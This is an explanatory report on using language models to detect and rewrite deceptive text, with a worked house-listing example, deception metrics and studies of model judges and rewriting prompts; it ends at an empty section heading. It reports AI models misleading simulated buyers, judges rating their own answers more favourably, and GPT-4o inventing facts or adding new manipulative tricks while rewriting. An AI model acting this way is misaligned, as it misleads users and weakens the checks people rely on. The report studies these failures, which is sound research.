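# Prompting language models to detect and rewrite deceptive text: methods, alternatives and tests

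## What makes a text deceptive and what rewriting can change

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rewrite passages so that they mislead readers less. The request can be a single line, such as "make this less deceptive", with no rules, examples or steps. Researchers have also built more elaborate procedures, including longer prompts, separate searches for the deceptive passages, criticism before revision, fact look-ups and models trained for the job. How much any of these can achieve depends on what makes a text deceptive and on what a model can repair when it has little besides the text.

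In this report, deceptive text means text that tends to give readers false beliefs or to keep alive false beliefs they already hold. This wording is close to that of *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which defines deception by language models through its effect on the people who receive the output. Deceptive text need not contain a lie, and its writer need not have wanted to mislead anyone, though this last point is controversial.

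An invented house listing will serve as the example throughout:

> Spacious three-bedroom home close to the station, with a refurbished kitchen.

The house does have three bedrooms, but the station is a 25-minute walk away, the kitchen dates from 2012, and the house flooded last winter. A buyer who reads the listing will probably expect a short walk, a fairly new kitchen and no major problems. All three expectations would be wrong, even though almost nothing the estate agent wrote is plainly false.

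### How a text misleads

False statements are the simplest case. In its guidance *Unfair commercial practices*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, gives the example of a trader who advertises a house with three bedrooms when it has two and a box room too small for a bed. Anyone with a floor plan can check the claim.

The refurbished kitchen is a harder case because the phrase is true. The kitchen was refurbished in 2012, but buyers will assume the work is recent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon calls a true statement that intentionally implies a falsehood a palter. One of his examples is an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping to pass for a richer physician. Shi and colleagues use the term pragmatic distortion for technically true statements that mislead through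 framing, emphasis or implication. "Close to the station" is a borderline case between a palter and a falsehood, because no agreed distance makes it false, but many buyers would call it false at 25 minutes.

The text misleads by leaving out the flood. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC (1983)), an omission is deceptive when readers needed the missing fact to avoid being misled by the rest of the text or by an expectation it creates, not merely when more information would have helped. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, is stricter and counts silence as concealment only if the withheld fact was known and material, and its absence would leave the user with a false understanding. A recent flood is clearly material to a house sale. *Material information in property listings* (2025), a UK housing ministry consultation, includes flood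 risk in its list of facts that may be material. It also cites trading-standards data suggesting that only about 35% of listings contain adequate information, so the agent's silence is fairly ordinary practice.

A text can also mislead through its arrangement, even when every sentence is accurate. The British guidance describes an advertisement for heavily discounted televisions whose tiny footnote limits the offer to a few sets in one shop. It also describes a pop-up that urges shoppers to be quick because ten people have just bought the product. The purchases are real, but the warehouse is full. *AVCORP* (2026), which catalogues deceptive tactics, uses the label "misframing" for accurate information in a skewed or misleading context. The Federal Trade Commission looks at the net impression of a whole advertisement, and warns that accurate body text may not make up for a false headline and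 that a disclaimer may not correct a deceptive message. A model that adds a caveat at the end of a text but leaves the opening line alone may therefore change the overall impression very little.

Pressure and deception only partly overlap. A false countdown clock pressures buyers by giving them a false belief about a deadline. Funeral staff who tell a grieving relative that a cheap coffin would shame the family also apply pressure, but they may not create any false belief about coffins. British law treats such conduct separately, as an aggressive practice. Cohen (2017) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that some manipulation causes false beliefs and still does not amount to deception. Because the two overlap, experiments on manipulative text are relevant to deceptive text, but removing pressure from a text does not by itself correct anyone's beliefs.

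Research has concentrated on fabrication, the easiest of these faults. Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks of deception by language models and found that all of them test for fabricated content, 18% test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. These benchmarks measure whether models deceive, not whether they can repair someone else's prose. Still, the imbalance is a problem for a listing whose faults are almost all omissions or pragmatic distortions.

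### Whether deception requires intent

Suppose the agent never walked to the station and copied "close" from the seller's notes. Has the agent deceived anyone?

Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with the dictionary definition of deceiving, which is causing someone to believe what is false, and shows that it includes unintended cases. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects it to be about C. S. Lewis. By the dictionary definition, Steffi has deceived him. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that deception can be unintentional. Many others call such cases misleading rather than deceptive. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally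 causing someone to have false beliefs. A middle position holds that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whatever the individual intends. An estate agent who writes "close to the station" out of habit might qualify, if the phrase has remained common in the trade because it brings people to viewings.

The same split appears in research on AI. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) likewise counted an answer as deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead, and they excluded ordinary errors. To apply this standard, they had a second model read the question, the first model's written reasoning and its final answer, and compare them with a reference answer. The second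 model's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 out of 1.

So the intent standard can work where there is a record of the writer's reasoning. It is also useful, because blame depends on intent, and so does the remedy if the aim is to fix the writer. Shi and colleagues argue, for example, that a model that misleads as a side effect of training needs different treatment from one that misleads in pursuit of a goal.

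The reader of a house listing has no such record. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The same sentence could come from a model that lacks accurate information, is agreeing with what the user seems to think, or has an objective that the user's belief would serve. Although it takes internal causes seriously, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) grants that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm before anyone has established an intentionally deceptive mechanism. A person or model with only the text can't confidently infer the intent and has to judge the text by its likely effect on readers.

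Consumer law independently reached a similar conclusion. Under the FTC's three-part test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choices. The Commission need not show that the seller meant to mislead or that anyone was misled, although evidence of the seller's intent can help establish how consumers would understand a claim and whether it mattered.

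A test of likely effect has to specify whose beliefs to consider. Some reader will misunderstand any text, and the Commission does not hold sellers responsible for readings like that of a person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But it does treat a practice as deceptive if the practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and it adjusts the standard when a seller targets a particular group. For example, a landlord with thirty houses may automatically discount "close to the station", while a first-time buyer from another city may take it literally. The effect test also classes misleading but honest mistakes as deceptive, along with fraud. That seems acceptable for rewriting, provided that "deceptive" describes the text's effect on readers and does not accuse the writer.

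In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measure called belief misalignment, which is how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it.

### What the rewriting model knows

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model, usually instructions and material to work on. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction without worked examples, while few-shot prompting adds a handful, such as deceptive sentences paired with repaired ones. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. In this report, the reviser is the model that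 rewrites the text. A one-line instruction is a zero-shot prompt containing only the request to make a text less deceptive, manipulative or harmful.

The information available to a reviser depends on the task. A chatbot correcting its own draft answer has the conversation, its instructions and any documents it has looked up, and these may contain the truth. In a simulation by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model playing a house seller had a private list of the property's true features. In one sample exchange, the buyer asked about size and the seller described a small house as "quite spacious". A reviser with the same list could check that description against it. Often the reviser has no such list. If a model invented a citation because it had no real one, asking it to revise the sentence doesn't give it a real one.

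Developers can also use a reviser to clean training data, the text from which a later model will learn. The reviser typically sees each document without its source, and the collection is too large for people to check by hand. General knowledge can help the reviser recognize a well-known medical myth, but it doesn't help with a claim about one particular kitchen. Any mistake the reviser adds becomes part of the later model's training data.

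The remaining use is to protect readers, for example with a browser tool that rewrites a listing before a buyer reads it. The reviser has the agent's words and its own general knowledge. The agent knows about the flood but has a reason to keep quiet. Unless the tool can search for outside records, this use has the widest gap between what the reviser knows and what the reader needs to know.

### What can happen to the listing

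The table sets out what a reviser could do with each part of the listing.

| Part of the listing | Relevant fact | Repair from the text alone | Repair with outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spacious" | Floor area, which the agent does not give | Delete the adjective | Give the floor area |
| "close to the station" | 25 minutes on foot | Delete it, or note that the agent gives no distance | Give the walking time |
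| "refurbished kitchen" | The work dates from 2012 | Note that the agent gives no date | Give the year |
| No mention of flooding | The house flooded last winter | At most, suggest that buyers ask about flooding | Report the flood |

Deletion helps because it replaces a false belief with ignorance. Mahon notes an argument that keeping people ignorant is not deceiving them, since not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing that it is Riga. The practical difference is larger, because a buyer who doesn't know how far away the station is can ask, whereas a buyer who thinks it is close has no reason to. But the reviser can't tell from the text alone whether the station is close. If it were three minutes away, the same edit would remove something true and useful.

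The agent's sentence leaves out the flood, so there is nothing to delete. Most buyers assume that a house on the market did not flood last winter, and rewording the sentence won't change that assumption. Repairing an omission requires facts from outside the text, or at least a guess about which facts are missing.

A reviser who has all the facts could remove the false beliefs by writing: "Three-bedroom home, 25 minutes' walk from the station. Kitchen refurbished in 2012. The house flooded last winter."

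Without them, the rewrite is more likely to be "Three-bedroom home near the station, with an updated kitchen." This removes the sales talk and other verbal signs of deception, but the buyer still expects a short walk, a recent kitchen and a dry house. The buyer could even be worse off if neutral wording earns more trust. Asad and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that delivery matters. They showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers and asked which one they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of comparisons, the annotators chose the answer with the higher commitment score, which is a model's own rating of how firmly it could defend the answer. The experiment did not test neutralised sales copy, so the inference is tentative.

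The reviser can also add an error. Asked to be specific, it might write "ten minutes' walk from the station", a figure with no source. Or it might overcorrect and write "a modest home some distance from the station, with a dated kitchen". That happens to be right about the station, but if the rooms are large, it gives the buyer a new false belief about the size of the house.

A single rewrite might give the correct walking time from a map, keep the word "refurbished", omit the flood and state the wrong number of bedrooms. A reader who compared it with the original only for tone would probably call it an improvement.

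## How to measure whether a rewrite is less deceptive

One way to check a rewritten listing is to ask a human or machine judge how deceptive it is. Another is to ask buyers what they believe about the house after reading it and compare their answers with the facts. The results can differ because a judge may approve of a calm, factual-sounding listing that still leaves buyers wrongly expecting a short walk to the station.

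Abdulhai and colleagues tried both approaches on the same set of conversations between pairs of language models. In these conversations, a seller invited a buyer to a viewing, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, or two players bargained over books, hats and balls. Every task except the bargaining game came with five statements, such as "the house has a garage", that were either true or false. A third model then scored the conversations, with the correct answers included in its prompt.

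### Five measures

Suppose the speaker sends n messages. For the deception count, the judge says whether each message is deceptive, and the score is the share of yeses:

> deception count = number of yes answers ÷ n

For the deception rating, the judge grades each message from 1 (not deceptive) to 5 (very deceptive), and the score is the average grade:

> deception rating = sum of the grades ÷ n

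The falsehood count works like the deception count, except that the judge says whether each message gives the listener false information:

> falsehood count = number of false messages ÷ n

The prompts for all of these have the judge assess intention by deciding whether a response is meant to deceive or whether it provides "deliberately false information". For a house listing, the judge should instead assess what a reasonable buyer would conclude.

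A speaker can also mislead without writing a sentence the judge would flag. In one charity conversation, the worker talked at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya but never mentioned that the charity had not yet helped 100 children, and the deception count was 0. In a nutrition conversation, a hedged remark about giving up carbohydrates turned the patient against something the scenario defined as effective. The falsehood count was 0, and the average rating was about 1, the lowest possible.

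The other two measures use the listener's beliefs. Let bᵢ(t) be the listener's belief in statement i after the speaker's t-th message, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let bᵢ(0) be the belief before the conversation. Deceptive regret adds up every change in belief, whatever its direction (Σ means "add up"):

> deceptive regret = (1/n) × Σₜ Σᵢ |bᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t−1)|

An honest speaker can score badly on this measure. One buyer first believed that a house had all five features on the list, when it had only three. The seller told the truth throughout, and the buyer ended with no false beliefs. But the buyer's beliefs changed six times over three messages, which gave a deceptive regret of 2 in a task where scores rarely went above 2.5.

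Belief misalignment brings in the truth. If φᵢ is 1 when statement i is true and 0 when it is false, then:

> belief misalignment = (1/n) × (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(n)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(0)|)

This score is the change in the listener's total distance from the truth from start to end, divided by the number of messages. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. The honest seller's buyer went from a distance of 2 to 0 in three messages, for a score of about −0.67. Only the listener's first and last beliefs affect the score, because changes in between cancel out.

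### Comparison with human ratings

Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate the deceptiveness of 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, on a five-point scale to see which measure best matched human opinion. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure rose and fell exactly in step with the human ratings.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages the judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
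| Deception rating | Judge's average grade from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages the judge calls false | 0.609 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's distance from the truth | 0.788 |

Both measures of belief did better than every measure that relies on a judge's opinion of the words. Deceptive regret's success is a little surprising, since it doesn't depend on the truth at all.

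Sixty conversations is a small sample, though. If we treat them as independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the figure for deceptive regret and extends to about the figure for the deception count. A direct test of the differences could be more precise, because all the measures come from the same conversations. Still, the logic of the formulas supports ranking belief misalignment above deceptive regret better than these correlations do.

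The comparison is evidence that belief misalignment tracks human raters' opinions of how deceptive a conversation seemed. It doesn't establish that a simulated buyer ends up with the same beliefs as a real one, because the listener was a model and a model estimated its beliefs. Nobody measured what real people believed after taking part in a conversation.

The published scores are also easy to misread. Abdulhai and colleagues, who later used belief misalignment as a training signal, rescaled their measures to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a raw score of 0, meaning no change in belief, would become about 0.67. The task's average of 0.419 would then mean that buyers had moved closer to the truth, not 0.419 further from it. Raw distances are easier to interpret.

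### Applying belief misalignment to the house listing

A listing is a single message, so n is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. The buyer can't ask questions, which makes omissions harder to recover from than in a conversation. The text also comes without a list of facts, so someone has to choose the statements and check them against a source other than the listing.

Errors in that answer key cause errors in the score. In the nutrition conversation above, the scenario listed "omitting all carbohydrates boosts energy" as true, so a fairly sensible warning was scored as misleading.

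Suppose a tester asks buyers how likely they think each of four statements is. The beliefs in the table are invented. The last column is for a rewrite that gives the year of the kitchen and the walking time but doesn't mention the flood.

| Statement | Truth | Before reading | After the original | After a change of tone only | After adding kitchen date and walking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
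| The kitchen is under three years old | False | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| The station is within ten minutes' walk | False | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| The house flooded last year | True | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The house has three bedrooms | True | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Total distance from the truth** | | **2.00** | **2.67** | **2.47** | **1.04** |
| **Belief misalignment** | | | **+0.67** | **+0.47** | **−0.96** |

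The distance from the truth is the belief itself for a false statement and 1 minus the belief for a true one. After the original listing, the total is 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.02 = 2.67.

The change of tone reduces the total by 0.20, so a tester who compared only the two versions would report an improvement, even though the buyer is still further from the truth than someone who never saw the listing. Detecting the improvement also requires fine-grained answers. Abdulhai and colleagues had the model estimate each belief as a single whole number. If buyers could answer only true or false, the original and the calmer version would get the same score, since 0.9 and 0.8 both round to "true".

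The version with the kitchen date and walking time scores very well by comparison, leaving the buyer about half as far from the truth as before reading. But 0.95 of the remaining 1.04 comes from the flood, which is probably the fact most likely to change the buyer's decision. Testers should report the score for each statement separately, because the total doesn't show this.

Belief misalignment gives omissions especially low scores because it measures the change in belief. The buyer already thought a flood unlikely, and the listing moved that belief from 0.10 to 0.05. This adds only 0.05 to the score, although the buyer ends up 0.95 away from the truth. This is a problem if deceptive text includes text that sustains existing false beliefs.

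The charity conversation has the same problem. Abdulhai and colleagues present it as a success for their measure, which gave it a score of 0.25 when the deception count was 0. But according to the beliefs they list, the donor already thought before the first message that the charity had helped 100 children, so the worker's silence on that point added nothing to the score. The score came from two other statements: the donor wrongly came to believe that the charity was new and had high overheads, and stopped believing in the Kenyan kitchen the worker had described. For omissions, the distance between the reader's beliefs and the truth after reading is more informative than the change in that distance.

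Deceptive regret would be an even worse measure, because it can rank the most honest version of a listing as the most deceptive. Suppose a rewrite also disclosed the flood and raised the buyer's belief in it to 0.98. The total distance from the truth would fall to 0.11, but deceptive regret would rise from 1.63 for the original listing to 1.89.

The choice of statements also affects the result. Because the original listing tells buyers about the three bedrooms, including that statement lowers its belief misalignment from 1.15 to 0.67. A tester could make almost any text look better by asking about more things that it describes accurately.

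One way to choose statements is to write down what a reader will probably conclude from the text, then what the evidence supports, and ask about the differences. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) builds a framework around this comparison. It found that five recent models could often work out the likely reader interpretation, which is useful for drafting questions, but had much more trouble identifying how a text misled people.

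Deciding which facts matter enough to include is harder. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues found that two leading models barely agreed beyond chance when they graded the importance of details from medical consultations without written criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric. So a tester should probably write down what makes a fact material before choosing the statements.

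### Why a lower detector score proves little

An easier test is to run a detector, a model that labels text as deceptive or not, on the original and the rewrite. If the rewrite gets a lower deception score, it might be less deceptive, or it might only lack the wording that the detector relies on.

*ConspEmoLLM-v2* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of this. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite tweets promoting COVID-19 conspiracy theories in a neutral or positive tone without changing their meaning. GPT-4o then compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers discarded any it judged to have changed the content or intention. On a sample of 100 rewrites, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with a human evaluator's, with a kappa of about 0.88 for each tone.

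The table shows the share of conspiracy tweets that each detector caught. ConspEmoLLM is a specialised detector that uses emotional cues, and its second version was also trained on rewritten tweets.

| Detector | Original tweets | Neutral rewrites | Positive rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConspEmoLLM | 61.9% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| ChatGPT | 94.7% | 62.5% | 32.8% |
| ConspEmoLLM-v2 | 88.1% | 97.6% | 96.0% |

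Anyone who used the first ConspEmoLLM to evaluate the neutral rewrites would conclude that most of the conspiracy content was gone, even though the researchers had kept only rewrites that preserved it. Retraining fixed the problem for these two kinds of rewriting, but other kinds could expose other weaknesses.

The experiment is limited because GPT-4o filtered its own rewrites and nobody tested what readers believed. Some of the neutral versions may also have been slightly less misleading than the originals. For example, one original stated as fact that the director of the World Health Organization was guilty of killing his own people, while the neutral version reported "allegations" about "actions against citizens". Both GPT-4o and the human evaluator counted this as the same message.

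Only 174 of the 360 positive rewrites in the test set passed the filter. One that failed had removed the conspiracy theory, turning an attack on the World Health Organization into a bland call for transparency. Other rewrites had only disguised theirs, and a detector could give both kinds of rewrite the same low score.

Language models can reword false statements so that people believe them and detectors classify them as truthful. When a developer cleans training data, a rewritten document might therefore remain misleading but pass a filter that would have caught the original.

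### How reliable model judges are

A general-purpose model judge is more flexible than a detector because it can compare a text with a set of facts. But model judges are much better at finding errors in a text than at finding omissions.

Fox and colleagues, who work at an evaluation company, tested this with AI-written notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, the copy left out a fact from the consultation. In the rest, it added or altered one. The judges had the full transcript. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy got the lower score 79–94% of the time for additions and alterations, and 50–63% of the time for omissions. Guessing would give 50%.

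Those figures come from comparing the scores of the two notes in a pair. With only one note, as in ordinary use, the judges were almost no help in detecting omissions. The strongest design flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones. Some designs that gave a yes/no verdict on completeness flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of clean notes.

Rewording the prompt and taking several votes did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version caught 24.6% of omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. Another caught 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, but Fox and colleagues ran the eight basic designs without extended reasoning, and other settings might do better.

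A judge of the house listing has less information than these judges, because no document it can see mentions the flood. If a tester gives it a list of facts that includes the flood, the judge can check them one at a time. Asking only whether anything important is missing is likely to produce a fairly random answer.

Omission was also the main failure in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, where Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked five mid-sized models about 500 contested historical events. The requests were for texts such as museum labels, textbook passages and social media posts. Three model judges compared each answer with a factual account and with a revisionist account, which a government or movement had distorted for political ends. Answers that strayed from the facts tended to soften or omit the worst ones, for instance by describing a genocide as population displacement. They seldom endorsed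 the revisionist version outright. Softening or omission made up 54.5% of the scores for GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers and was the largest category for most of the models.

The judges disagreed about how common the failures were. For GPT-4.1-mini, one judge put the rate of non-factual answers at 8%, another at 17% and the third at 28%. But they ranked the models similarly, with all three placing Mistral-7B last and Grok-3-mini first.

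This suggests that a judge may correctly identify the better of two rewriting methods even if its estimate of the remaining deception is unreliable. However, the judges' rankings no longer agreed when the researchers asked the models for revisionist answers. GPT-5-nano gave its two lowest rates to GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini, while another judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave the same two models its highest. A ranking from a single judge may therefore be wrong too.

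The judges also agreed more on a yes-or-no verdict than on a rating. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 on whether an answer was closer to the factual account, but at most 0.35 on how far it had strayed, rated on a four-point scale. This is consistent with how poorly the 1 to 5 deception rating did in the comparison with human opinion. The extra precision of a rating may be mostly noise.

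Five people labelled 30 of the historical answers, and the majority verdict of the three judges matched the human majority 86% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but 30 answers is a very small sample, and majorities tend to be more stable than individual raters. The people agreed only moderately with one another, though, so the inconsistent labels can't all be due to the judges.

Agreement among judges varies even when they share detailed instructions. Asad and colleagues gave four models the same rubric for deception and the same 600 answers, and kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.39 to 0.80. The rubric also requires evidence of intent, so most house listings would probably pass even if they left buyers with false beliefs.

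The judge may also favour the reviser's work if both are the same model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked that same answer. The outside rankings are needed because a strong model might prefer its own answers simply because they are better. The bias appeared even when the judges did not know who had written each answer, so hiding the authors' names is not enough to prevent it. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias.

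A judge that is a different model from the rewriter may still be biased towards the rewriter's output if both belong to the same model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports signs of this bias within the Qwen family, in tests of judges that handle images as well as text. A judge from a different developer is a safer choice.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that judges can also respond to the order, length and sentiment of the texts they compare. Sentiment is a particular concern because a judge that favours a certain tone could reward a rewrite for a change in tone that doesn't affect what the buyer believes.

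### Simulated readers

Reader tests avoid some of these problems because they don't involve judging whether a text is deceptive. But recruiting people for every rewrite is expensive. A model can play the reader instead, as in the conversations Abdulhai and colleagues studied, but recent comparisons of models with real people are fairly discouraging.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, in the role of the original poster, then classified each reply as changing their view or not. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, when guessing would be wrong about half the time. Their chance-corrected agreement with the human outcomes (kappa) ranged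 from 0.08 to 0.18, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest.

Using several models would not necessarily help. Some were persuaded too rarely and others too often, but they agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. They also responded to different features of the text than people did. Assertive wording made a reply slightly more persuasive to people but had no reliable effect on the models. If the same is true of house listings, simulated buyers would understate the benefit of toning down a confident false claim. The forum mostly concerns opinions and policies rather than checkable facts, so the results may not fully apply to listings.

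Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, matched simulated readers to individual people. They recruited 391 participants in the UK, who gave their opinions on topics such as universal basic income before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models each predicted every participant's final opinion, using a profile of that participant.

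When the models were given the participant's real starting opinion, five of the six predicted the final opinion with no overall bias in either direction, but their typical errors were 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to generate the starting opinion themselves, they failed to predict the final one. Their simulated opinions also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

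The starting belief should therefore come from real people. In the house example, the model shouldn't invent the buyer's initial belief of 0.3 that the kitchen is recent. A simulated buyer who starts from an unrealistic belief may respond unrealistically to both versions, even though the starting belief in principle cancels out when a tester subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's.

A tester could also start with a small group of real buyers and check whether the simulated buyers change their beliefs by similar amounts. One way, described in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), is to correlate the changes in the models' ratings with the changes in people's.

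Tests with a simulated reader can understate the harm from omissions, because the model playing the reader may already know the missing facts. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines assistants that leave out important facts because of a stored preference for short answers. In its reader test, a GPT-6 Luna model played a non-expert, read an answer and made a plan, and a second model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. It judged 20% of plans harmful or uninformed in the baseline condition and no more than 23% in any other, even though some answers were only a few words long. The paper attributes this to the simulated reader filling the gaps from its own knowledge. The simulated reader also said it would check something before acting in 86–99% of cases.

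That is sensible, but it is a poor test of the listing. A simulated buyer who routinely looks up the flood history would make the agent's silence seem harmless, even though a first-time buyer might never think to check.

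## One-line instructions compared with longer prompts

The most direct test of a one-line instruction comes from web design. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the code of manipulative web pages and asked it to "Make that less manipulative". They then repeated the experiment with 12 rules added to the prompt. The rules helped a lot, but flaws in the comparison make the size of the benefit uncertain.

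### GPT-4o on manipulative web pages

The researchers built 26 pages and parts of pages. Twenty-one used tricks common on shopping sites, such as countdown timers, claims of high demand, buttons that look disabled, and "confirmshaming" (wording that makes people feel guilty for saying no). The other five were fair and were included to check whether the model would leave them alone.

GPT-4o redesigned each page and then received its own redesign back with another request to make it less manipulative, for ten rounds. Five repetitions of the whole process produced 1,300 redesigns per prompt. The researchers compared every redesign with the original page and gave it one of five scores:

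- 2 if the manipulation was gone
- 1 if part of it was gone
- 0 if the page was neither more nor less manipulative
- −1 if the page was more manipulative or lacked relevant information
- −2 if it was far more manipulative, contained invented facts or functions, or had lost something essential, such as the button to complete a purchase

Both prompts did best in the third round. The table shows the results for the deceptive designs.

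| Third-round result | One-line instruction | With 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Page broken or falsified | 16% | 3% |
| Mean score | 0.79 | 1.57 |

The difference was even larger on the fair pages. With the one-line instruction, only 44% of the third-round redesigns were no worse than the original. With the rules, only one redesign was worse. Schäfer and colleagues report that the one-line instruction did not harm the fair designs in most rounds, so the third may have been unusually bad. Still, a browser tool that rewrites every listing will process many honest ones, and a reviser that damages half of them would be hard to justify.

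Some redesigns made from one-line instructions replaced one trick with another. GPT-4o quickly deleted the guilt-inducing text from the confirmshaming designs, for instance, but often made one of the buttons look greyed out. It also invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time, changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and added a button for rejecting cookies to a page that already had one. It reversed the meaning of one confusingly worded choice, so users would have done the opposite of what they intended.

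Most of the 12 rules were prohibitions aimed at these errors. The model was not to add information, change facts or numbers, invert a statement, remove buttons or make working buttons look inactive. It also had to make equally important buttons look the same. The first rule was to change nothing if the model found no manipulation, and the last was to list the changes with reasons.

The model did not always follow the instructions. Despite the rule against inverting statements, it reversed the meaning of one trick question in the first round and did not restore it in the other nine. In two similar designs, it also still wrote that users could cancel at any time.

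Repeating the request helped at first. With the rule prompt, every countdown timer was gone by the second round. After the third round, however, the one-line prompt's redesigns stopped improving significantly and had new faults, and the rule prompt's redesigns of whole pages became much worse. One possible reason is that each new request implies that something manipulative remains, so the model changes something else.

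### How far the result supports longer prompts

Schäfer and colleagues wrote their rules after studying the errors the one-line instruction caused on these 26 designs, then tested the rules on the same designs. The rules would therefore probably improve results less on new pages.

Two authors discussed each one-line redesign until they agreed on a score, but only one author rated the redesigns from the rule prompt. A more lenient rater could account for part of the gap. The scores are expert opinions about manipulation, since nobody asked users what they believed or chose after seeing the pages. They also cover some tricks, such as guilt-inducing wording, that need not create a false belief.

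The researchers sent the 12 rules only in the first round and the one-line instruction in every later round. But the earlier conversation, including the instruction to follow the rules "from now on", was still in the model's context, so the rules probably still had some influence. It is unknown whether repeating them would have slowed the later decline.

Of the table's rows, I would give the most weight to the fall in broken or falsified pages, because whether a button is missing doesn't depend on who rates the page.

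According to the published percentages, about a third of the rise in the mean score comes from the model doing less damage to pages, and the rest comes from more thorough removal of manipulation. The two are linked, since a page that the model breaks can't count as repaired. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the rules would prevent fewer errors in newer models if those models already make fewer of them without being told.

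### The rule prompt on real websites

*DPGuard*, a bachelor's thesis by vom Bruch (2025) from the same research group, describes a browser extension that uses the 12 rules plus three technical ones. The user selects part of a page, and the extension replaces it with a model's rewrite. The thesis reports 240 runs on ten of the earlier designs and ten live web pages, using GPT-4o and a smaller model that ran on a desktop computer.

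The models fully removed the manipulation in 31 runs and reduced it in 47. They left the page unchanged in 74 runs, made it worse in 22 and failed to process it in 66. Two of the 20 pages were fair, so 24 runs had nothing to fix. The models removed or reduced the manipulation in 78 of the other 216 runs, a little over a third.

About half of the runs on the researchers' own designs improved them, compared with one in eight on live pages, and no run fully removed the manipulation from a live page. Much of this was because live pages often contained more code than the models could handle. The models also edited live pages less carefully. About half of the live-page runs they could process changed something unrelated to the manipulation. On the *Guardian*'s cookie banner, the local model removed a yellow highlight but kept the heading that began "Rejection hurts". It also reversed the wording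 of a fair newsletter checkbox, so that users would think they had to tick it to opt out.

Vom Bruch did not test the one-line instruction, so the thesis doesn't show whether the rules still gave an advantage on live pages. But its results suggest that the 91% success rate on the original designs is a poor predictor of success in ordinary use.

### Models' own deceptive habits

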